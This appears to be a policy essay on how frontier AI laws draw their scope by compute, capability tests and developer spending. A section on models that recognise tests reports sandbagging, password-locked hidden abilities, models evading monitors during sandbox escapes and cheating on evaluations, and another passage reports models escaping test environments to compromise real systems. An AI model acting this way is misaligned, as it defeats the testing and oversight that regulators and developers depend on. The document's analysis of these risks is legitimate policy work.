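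The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier" also requires a comparison. Suppose 4 out of 100 novices using a search engine produce a workable plan for making a pathogen, and 12 out of 100 do so with the model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, but 88 novices still fail. The order did not specify whether a court should look at the ratio, the eight extra successes or something else. It also did not say whether the comparison group may use last year's chatbots, which matters because a new model adds less when older ones already help. If a statute names the ability, someone still has to write a test protocol that answers these questions.

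### Outcomes and the superintelligence bill

An outcome test describes what an AI system could bring about, by whatever means. The most prominent British example is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction risk from AI, drafted the bill. According to Mondaq (2026), it would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

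ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition has an advantage over a list of abilities because it would include a system that overcame the authorities by an unforeseen method. It is also closer to what the public worries about than a benchmark score is.

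But whether a system meets the definition depends partly on how well the authorities defend themselves. An AI system that could disable police computers in January might be unable to after a security upgrade in June. The definition may also cover more than intended. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a cyberattack in late November took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline, and that Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. The department is part of the government, and the attack hampered its work. The definition in ControlAI's draft does not require the AI to act without human direction. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a tool already in use was a superintelligence, although "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" would be hard to prove.

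A second proposal uses narrower wording. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* concerns a change to another bill, on cyber security, and defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would have to be able to do all three autonomously, so the attack on the department would fall far short of the definition.

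Nobody can safely test for either outcome. An evaluator cannot let a system try to neutralise the armed forces, for example, because a successful attempt would cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. The draft bill therefore regulates four "precursor skills": cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. In each case, the system must be able to act independently, with no meaningful human direction. In practice, then, the outcome test relies on another kind of capability threshold, based on a list of dangerous abilities.

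The precursor skills greatly widen the law. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to intentionally do anything designed to facilitate superintelligence, including work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Suppose a developer trains a model to find flaws in hospital software so that engineers can repair them. The same training would probably make the model better at breaking in, and the draft rules out good intentions as a defence. The developer could argue that it designed the training to improve security, but a court might find that hard to separate from improving the model's ability to attack. An individual convicted of the offence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

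The bill has attracted support but is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons scheduled the second reading, its first debate on the principle of a bill, for 13 November. Mondaq expected the bill to make little progress after that without government support. Private members' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

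### Closer to the risk

A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A capability threshold removes the first of these steps. It also continues to mark the same level of ability when training becomes more efficient. This advantage matters much more since Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models than it did when California chose its threshold.

A model's risk depends on more than its abilities. A model that can design pathogens is less dangerous in a secure government laboratory than on a public website. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers defining frontier models by risk, which could exclude capable models that are demonstrably safe, but finds that risk is even harder to measure than ability. For a law that applies before release, ability is probably the closest a drafter can get to measuring risk, because nobody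 yet knows who will use the model or for what.

### How much a result depends on the test

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. It will probably fail if the testers allow only one attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a chance of over 99% in 100. A real attacker can often try many times, so a test with one attempt would be misleading. Better tools, longer reasoning and a few days of fine-tuning can also raise the score. If a statute's only test is whether a model "can" break into a network, it leaves these conditions unspecified.

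Developers who want to stay below the threshold have a reason to test half-heartedly. A protocol should therefore set a minimum effort, for instance by requiring testers to use the best publicly available tools and spend at least a stated sum on each task. Even then, a model's failure on a task shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed.

Chance also affects the score. A law might cover any model that can complete half of a large pool of hacking tasks, with a test that uses 100 of them chosen at random. A model that can complete 45% of the pool should be outside the law, but it has about an 18% chance of completing at least half of the chosen tasks. With 1,000 tasks, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

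A test can also wrongly place a model outside the law, and a developer could exploit this. A model that could complete 55% of the pool should be inside the law, but it has about a 13% chance of completing fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks. If its developer ran five tests, each with new tasks, the chance that at least one score would fall below the threshold is about even. The developer could then report only that score. A rule requiring developers to report every test they run would prevent this with almost no added burden.

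More tasks would reduce the error, but the tasks that matter most are becoming very expensive to make. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Setting the human times for 100 27-hour tasks would take 2,700 hours of skilled work, even if only one person did each task.

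METR also found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by about ten in a year. At that rate, the best public models would reach about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Testers would then need tasks that take a skilled person about that long. They would have to commission these tasks well in advance, and models might exceed that level before the tasks were ready.

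That problem affects a fixed threshold much less than a relative one. A regulator needs only tasks of around eight hours to check whether a model has passed an eight-hour horizon, even if the model can do far longer ones. Finding out how far the model is behind the leader means measuring the leader too. The growing difficulty of measurement is therefore a reason to prefer named abilities at a fixed level to rankings.

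### Models that recognise a test

A language model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may respond differently when tested. It could hide an ability during the test and use it later. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people.

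Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that developers can induce it. They prompted models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their general scores almost unchanged, and trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. A capability threshold gives a dishonest developer a motive to do the same.

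Testers often look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The reasoning can show whether the model didn't know how to exploit a flaw, or worked out the exploit and then decided to give a wrong answer. This check is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

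These results show that models can hide dangerous abilities when told to, but they do not establish that models commonly do so on their own initiative. This is still a problem for drafters, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model belongs outside the law if models can hide their abilities.

Models can also score too high. According to Mondaq, the institute has studied "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks the rules, and its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If a model finds the answer key to a biology test, its score does not show that it understands biology, although finding the key may be evidence of other worrying abilities.

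High scores are easier to check than low ones. If a model appears to have broken into a test network, an engineer can check the logs to confirm it, but a failure leaves much less to examine. A law can therefore treat a verified success as conclusive and a failure as provisional. It could also require developers to give testers a version of the model without safeguards and to let them fine-tune it, since fine-tuning often reveals hidden abilities.

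### Whether developers can know in advance

The main legal objection to capability thresholds is that a developer cannot know before training whether one will apply to its model. This may be because the threshold is worded so vaguely that even a developer with perfect knowledge of its model could not be sure what the law requires, or because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, even if the wording is clear.

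Vagueness is a serious problem when the penalty is criminal. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that the criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. Under ControlAI's draft, an improvement in a precursor skill is "material" if an expert would consider it a "meaningful increase" on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Two experts could easily disagree about that, so the draft is open to criticism as too vague. Ministers could prescribe test methods and thresholds, but the results would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof.

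The European Court of Human Rights has been more tolerant of such wording than this might suggest. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), it accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and it expected professionals to take special care in judging the risks of their work. A frontier developer with a legal department and hundreds of engineers would struggle to argue that it could not foresee what the law required. Still, Parliament can avoid most disputes about foreseeability by publishing exact test protocols before any duty begins.

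Clear wording would not resolve the second complaint, about unknown facts, but many laws already deal with that problem. A British business must register for value added tax if its turnover over the past 12 months exceeds a set amount, or if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its turnover in the next 30 days alone will exceed that amount. A frontier AI law could similarly require developers to give notice when they have reasonable grounds to expect that a planned model will meet the threshold. If the threshold is 50% of the hacking tasks, a developer whose current model completes 48% could not credibly claim to be surprised when its next model meets it.

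Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, especially when a new training method works better than expected, so the law should judge the developer by what it knew. ControlAI's draft does some of this in its recklessness offence, which would require the court to consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results. A company training its first model has no earlier results to forecast from, so even an honest one might give no notice.

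A safe harbour would protect developers who make honest mistakes. A developer that followed the official protocol and reported all its results could treat a model as outside the law's scope until new evidence appeared, and would face no penalty for the period before that. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for people who audit AI systems or research their safety in good faith. Those people would have to follow established best practice, and victims would still need to have a remedy. The same limits would suit a safe harbour for developers, which should not protect a company that tested carelessly or stop an injured person from suing.

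The third reply is to use training compute or research spending to determine who must test, and to impose the heavy duties only after a model has shown a dangerous ability. No company would then have to guess whether those duties applied to it. This works well for duties at release, but less well for protecting the weights during training, because a thief could steal a dangerous model before anyone had tested the finished version. Tests at fixed points in the training run would reduce this risk but cause some delay.

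Together, these replies answer most of the objection, but they also show that a capability threshold is not enough on its own. The forecast rule needs earlier models to forecast from, and the third reply depends on a different measure.

### Who runs the tests

A statute with a capability threshold would have to give testers a right of access, because if testing were voluntary, a developer could stay outside the law by refusing the test. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, evidence to the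 Commons business committee showed that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

Private auditors could do some of the work, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial links to developers and to work under standard terms, with a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One option would be a levy that developers pay to the regulator, which would then choose the auditor.

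Even a well-paid and independent auditor cannot yet rule out significant deception by the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the fourth, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A regulator who used today's audits to decide which models a law covers would therefore have to trust developers to some extent, including about whether they had trained a model to underperform.

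A government tester needs money and staff. The Associated Press reports that the US equivalent of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. That is a large sum for a testing body, but the institute would have to examine every model selected by a low first filter, not only the few that developers now choose to share.

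Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from environments built to test their hacking skills and had compromised Hugging Face's systems. According to Mondaq, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, apparently because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner about internet access. A law that requires such tests should also set rules for containing them, so that they do not lead to more attacks on real companies.

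### A definition kept by a technical body

These details are a strong reason to let a technical body maintain the test. Parliament can decide to cover models that can break into well-defended networks, but it can't sensibly decide how many attempts a model should get or which programming tools it may use, and it couldn't revise those choices every few months. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests putting a general description of capability in the statute and specific, measurable criteria in regulations. An agency can usually recruit more technical expertise than a legislature and update its rules faster.

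A technical body can also keep some of the test secret. If it published every question, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer reliably measure what a model can do. But a developer should not face a penalty based on a test it cannot challenge. The body could publish the method and sample questions, and let an independent expert examine the rest if a developer appealed.

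The democratic objection to this arrangement is that the body setting the pass mark decides who has legal duties. The same paper warns that a very broad delegation would let unelected officials control which models count. The business committee's plan to leave decisions about acceptable risk to ministers is a reasonable answer. The institute could then decide how to measure an ability but could not add a new one to the list.

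The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate in Britain. It already tests frontier models and, according to 10 Downing Street, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If other countries adopted the same tests, a result from one could count in another. However, developers now share models with the institute voluntarily, and some might share less if its findings could bring them under the law. This is another reason to give the institute a right of access at the same time.

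A schedule along these lines could be quite short:

> (1) An AI model meets the capability condition if tests under the official protocol show that it can:
>
> (a) give an expert or a non-expert substantial help in making a weapon that could kill large numbers of people;
>
> (b) break into a well-defended computer network without human direction; or
>
> (c) carry out a substantial AI research project without human direction.
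>
> (2) Testers must disregard safeguards that make the model refuse, and must also test the model with modifications that a skilled person could make cheaply.
>
> (3) The AI Security Institute must publish the protocol, which must state the tools, the number of attempts and the result required for each ability.
>
> (4) A developer must notify the regulator before training a model that it has reasonable grounds to expect will meet the condition.
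>
> (5) A developer that follows the protocol and reports every result may treat a model as not meeting the condition until it has reason to doubt those results.

The flagship would meet paragraphs (a) and (b). The start-up's model would meet (b) even after much better models had appeared. The translator would meet none of the paragraphs. The virus-design model would meet (a), because that paragraph includes help to experts, but the law would cover it only if Parliament also removed "general-purpose" from the definition of a frontier model. Including help to experts creates a difficulty, because much ordinary laboratory software also gives them substantial help with biology. The protocol would therefore have to compare the model with the tools virologists already use.

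## Drawing the line by who develops the model

Under an entity-based test, the law covers a company if it earns or spends more than a set amount, so nobody has to count the operations in a training run or find out what a model can do. This test is the closest of the three cut-off tests to Labour's promise to bind a "handful of companies".

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should cover large developers, regardless of the properties of their individual models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the paper. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

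Some risks of AI development do not come from a model. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, which a foreign state could steal and use to build powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch saboteurs. A law that regulates only how a company handles its models would not address these failures.

Other risks arise when a company uses several models together. Suppose a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Testers who examined each model separately might pass both, but the agent could become dangerous if it had access to the weaker model. A company might also use a powerful model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, and the risk would then depend partly on the company's staff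 and other software.

A law that regulates models must also specify when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball noted in an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that developers update the weights of their models almost weekly. If each update counted as a new model, a company might have to publish 50 safety reports a year, but if none did, it could change a model completely without publishing any. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models, and report separately when it made a decision likely to add a substantial new ability.

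They also object that a capability threshold gives a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its models. Duties that depend on the company's budget apply whatever it finds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's precedents are finance and insurance, where American law often regulates firms according to their size. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank continuously. Drug regulators can instead approve products one at a time, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their products and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them.

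Most of these arguments support giving companies duties that cover all their work, and a law can do that without using a company's size to decide who has the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and suggest, as a possible intermediate step, a law that covers any developer with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations and then regulates the whole company. Only the arguments about incentives and about how often the law would need updating favour a financial trigger.

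### Why they chose spending

The sample clause in the Carnegie paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the amount as an illustration, and say a law could count only spending on computing. They favour this kind of trigger because a high threshold spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most. They also expect it to need revising less often than a compute threshold, and think legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow changes in companies than changes in models.

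Another advantage of using spending rather than revenue is that a developer pays for chips and researchers before it has a model to sell. The words "plans to spend" let the law apply before training starts, which is necessary for a duty to notify the regulator.

The sample clause still has to describe a type of model. It counts only research intended to produce a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human thinking. Without that limit, the test would cover a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software. The developer only has to know its own goal to apply the limit, which is much easier than measuring the abilities of the model it has built.

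### California's large-developer tier

California uses the developer's revenue. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 at first relied on compute alone, and legislators then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' objections (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

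The AGORA text lists what a "large frontier developer" must do on top of every frontier developer's basic duties:

- It must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and decides whether a model is safe enough for extensive internal use.
- It must review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.
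- When it releases a frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved.
- It must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell them each month what it has done about their reports.

Revenue also determines who can be fined. The act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that concealed a serious safety incident would break the law without risking that penalty, though its employees could still sue if it punished them for speaking out.

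Although the tier depends on the company, most of its duties concern frontier models, which the act defines by compute, so a large developer's framework need not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. California has therefore adopted a company test without the company-wide duties that most attracted Ball and Ramakrishnan to the approach.

New York now has the same $500 million threshold. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments replaced a test based on a model's training cost with one based on its developer's revenue.

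New York also makes more use of the fact that its law covers few companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement with the regulator every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would help an official work out which companies belong to the same group.

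### Spending tests in Congress

The first federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, followed California. Its threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would cover companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the one on frontier safety went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

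The July text of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It is "very large" if the revenue was above $5 billion and the spending was at least $10 billion. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill.

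The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes duties that increase with each tier. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish information about its models. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would have to let a government-licensed body assess them continuously.

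The bill defines spending more carefully than the Carnegie paper does. It counts money when a company pays or owes it, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Suppose a laboratory buys $900 million of chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years. Only $180 million appears as an expense in the first year, but the bill would count whatever part of the $900 million is attributable to AI development.

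The laboratory must then work out how much of the $900 million is attributable to developing models, because the same chips may train models one month and answer customers' questions the next. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation. A British drafter should leave that spending out, because otherwise a company just below the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers.

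### Three developers compared

Suppose three developers have each used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so that only the financial tests distinguish them.

The first is Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, it earns $500 million in less than three days. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which puts its operating costs for the quarter at about $17.6 billion. Even if only part of that was spent on development, the company must be well above every spending threshold.

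The second developer is a hypothetical laboratory with rich investors and a strong model that it uses mainly for its own research. Each year it spends $1.5 billion on development and earns $10 million in revenue, which comes to $4.5 billion and $30 million over 36 months.

The third developer, also invented, is based in Asia and publishes its model weights for anyone to download. It earns $300 million a year worldwide, including $4 million from Britain, and spends $400 million a year on development. Over 36 months, that comes to $900 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in development spending.

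| Test | Anthropic | Well-funded laboratory | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Carnegie sample: spending above $1 billion in a year | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act, large: revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | Covered | Missed | Covered |
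| FRONTIER Act, very large: revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Covered | Missed | Missed |

The revenue test misses the well-funded laboratory because the laboratory has little to sell. This is a serious gap, since a company earns nothing directly from its best model if it keeps that model for internal use, and internal use is one of the risks the law is supposed to address. The FRONTIER Act also misses this laboratory, which spends more than four times the large tier's spending threshold but falls $20 million short of its revenue threshold. A drafter who adds a spending test to catch such laboratories should not also require revenue.

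The Carnegie test does not cover the foreign developer, but the FRONTIER Act includes it in the large tier. The Act's threshold is much lower because it requires a total of $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, while the Carnegie test requires $1 billion in one year.

The period also affects how soon a fast-growing company is covered. California uses the previous calendar year. If a company earned $400 million in 2025 and then grew twelvefold, roughly as Anthropic did between the two third quarters, it would earn $4.8 billion in 2026 and still be outside the large tier until January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate the totals every month.

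Anthropic's growth also weakens the claim that company traits change slowly. The list of leading developers has changed much less than their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted, but the developers' finances have not been stable. A fixed monetary threshold will cover more companies each year as the industry grows, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models.

### Affiliates and restructuring

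A company could try to avoid a financial test by splitting up. If a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year divides the work equally among three subsidiaries, each spends $600 million and none reaches the Carnegie threshold. California and New York prevent this by adding the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" to its own, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that bankruptcy, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies could plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

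The AGORA text covers control "directly or indirectly", whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the July text leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might correct this odd result, but the drafter should not rely on that.

The affiliate rule can also bring a small developer under the law. If the foreign developer belonged to a retail group with revenue of $100 billion, it would be a large frontier developer in California even though its own revenue was only $300 million. That is reasonable, because the group can afford the paperwork.

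Minority investors are harder to classify. If a cloud computing company owns 40% of the well-funded laboratory and supplies all its chips, it is unclear whether the company's revenue counts, because neither state's act defines "control". British company law offers two possible thresholds. A company is normally a subsidiary if another holds most of its voting rights, but the public register of people with significant control starts at more than 25% of the shares or votes. The lower threshold would include the cloud company. The law should also count computing that an investor provides in return for shares, since otherwise a laboratory could train a frontier model while spending very little money.

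### Foreign developers

Whether the law covers a foreign developer depends first on which revenue it counts. The American thresholds are not limited to sales in the state or country. If Britain counted only British revenue, the open-weight developer's figure would drop from $300 million to $4 million, which is below almost any threshold. People in Britain could still download its model and use it to attack British networks.

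A law must also have some connection with the territory. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A downloaded model running on a server in Manhattan would seem to meet that condition even if its developer had no office or customers there.

Enforcement is a separate problem. A developer with no staff or property in Britain could ignore a fine, and the regulator might be unable to check what it spent. Listed companies publish audited revenue, so outsiders can verify a revenue test more easily than a compute threshold, but a private foreign company may disclose nothing. Compute and capability thresholds have the same problem with foreign developers, so this is not a reason to prefer them. But a promise to bind the companies behind the most powerful models will be hard to keep if one of them operates entirely abroad.

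### Small teams and harmless giants

The more basic objection is that small organisations can have dangerous models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The law he signed a year later put its heaviest duties on an even narrower group.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists several ways to make a small model that keeps much of a large one's ability, including distillation and pruning, which removes the less useful weights. A small team could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. As training becomes more efficient, such a team could even afford to train a capable model from scratch. A financial threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover far more than a handful of companies.

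Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based law may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty. They reply that the leading companies would still create risks of their own and need supervision. That is a persuasive argument for regulating those companies, but regulating them would not protect against the university's virus designer.

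The opposite error is to cover a large company that has no dangerous model. A firm might spend $1.5 billion on a general-purpose model that turns out to be two years behind the best. Under the Carnegie test, it would have the same duties as Anthropic. If those duties were to report regularly and keep its weights secure, the mistake would do little harm, and the regulator would be ready if the firm's next model were more capable. An order to stop training would be much harder to justify based on spending alone.

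### Why most drafts also test the model

The American laws and bills use money to choose among developers that have already passed the 10^26 compute threshold. A revenue test could not work alone, because revenue may have nothing to do with AI. Thousands of companies, including supermarkets and airlines, earn more than $500 million a year. A spending test comes closer, but as the Carnegie clause shows, it must at least describe the models the money is spent on.

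British competition law takes a similar approach. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the competition regulator can impose special rules on a technology company only if its group has turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The regulator must also find that the company has entrenched market power in a particular digital activity. Parliament used the turnover test to limit how many companies could be regulated, and the market power test to establish a reason to regulate them.

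The manifesto's wording has the same two parts, since it refers to companies "developing the most powerful AI models". A financial test can identify the "handful" of companies, since Hendrix's list of five is close to the list of seven that ministers wrote to in 2023. However, a financial test cannot show that those companies' models are the most powerful.

Adding a model test brings back that test's weaknesses. If a company trained every one of its models with less than 10^26 operations, it would have no duties under SB 53 even if it earned $17 billion a quarter. After Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models were below that figure, this is a realistic possibility for an efficient developer. A British law could avoid the problem by letting high spending on general-purpose AI trigger the lighter duties without any model test:

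> (1) A person meets the developer condition if that person and any connected persons together:
>
> (a) spent more than the threshold amount on developing general-purpose AI models in the past 12 months; or
>
> (b) have reasonable grounds to expect to do so in the next 12 months.
>
> (2) Spending counts when a person incurs it, however the accounts treat it, and includes the value of computing that anyone supplies in return for shares or at a discount.
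>
> (3) Spending on security and on safety testing does not count.
>
> (4) Persons are connected if one controls the other, directly or indirectly, or if the same person controls both. Holding more than 25% of the shares or votes counts as control.
>
> (5) It does not matter where a person is established, or where the spending takes place.

With a threshold of $1 billion, this condition would cover Anthropic and the well-funded laboratory. It would cover the foreign developer only if Parliament lowered the threshold below $400 million, and even then the regulator could not enforce anything without that developer's cooperation.

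## Combining the tests and keeping the definition current

A frontier AI law can combine tests of training compute, capability and the developer's spending. Its scope then depends on whether a model must meet all of the tests or only one, and California's legislators switched from "or" to "and" in one bill in 2024. The scope also depends on who may revise the tests, because any figure in them will go out of date.

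### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators added this second test so that the bill would still cover highly capable models as training became more efficient.

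Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance ground and kept the compute threshold, but added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The table applies both versions to three invented models trained in 2026. It assumes that computing costs $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier examples, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

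| Training compute | Cost | May 2024 text ("or") | 10^26 alone | Final text ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 | $17 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $83 million | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The second model best shows how a fixed cost condition can raise the compute threshold. In 2024, training with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition at first excluded no model that met the compute condition. At the prices assumed here, $100 million now buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which has become the effective threshold. That threshold would keep rising as computing got cheaper, and only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure.

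Adding a condition to a definition with "or" can widen it but never narrow it, and adding one with "and" does the opposite. The choice also affects how the definition changes over time. A condition that covers fewer models each year will shrink the whole definition if it is joined with "and", and one that covers more will expand it if joined with "or". Drafters should therefore work out whether each condition will cover more or fewer models over time before joining them.

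The May text had a different weakness. It compared new models with a model trained above 10^26 operations in 2024, but according to Maldonado, the first model to pass that figure was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Developers would have had to guess the score of a model that nobody had released. A drafter who wants the same protection should name a real model or a fixed score.

A definition that requires a system to meet every test can exclude many powerful systems, as a bill now before Congress shows. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must have cost over $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.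 If a company released a system in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December, the bill would probably not cover that system until 2028. It would never cover a system that the developer kept for internal use. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model that the bill apparently would not have covered.

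Whether a law should join its tests with "or" or "and" depends on the duty it imposes. "Or" suits a duty to file a short notice, while an order to stop work justifies "and". Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Rep. Trahan's office explains. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of that risk and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. But the model must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so the Secretary could not suspend work on an equally dangerous model trained with less compute. The compute condition is unnecessary because the requirement of imminent danger is demanding enough by itself.

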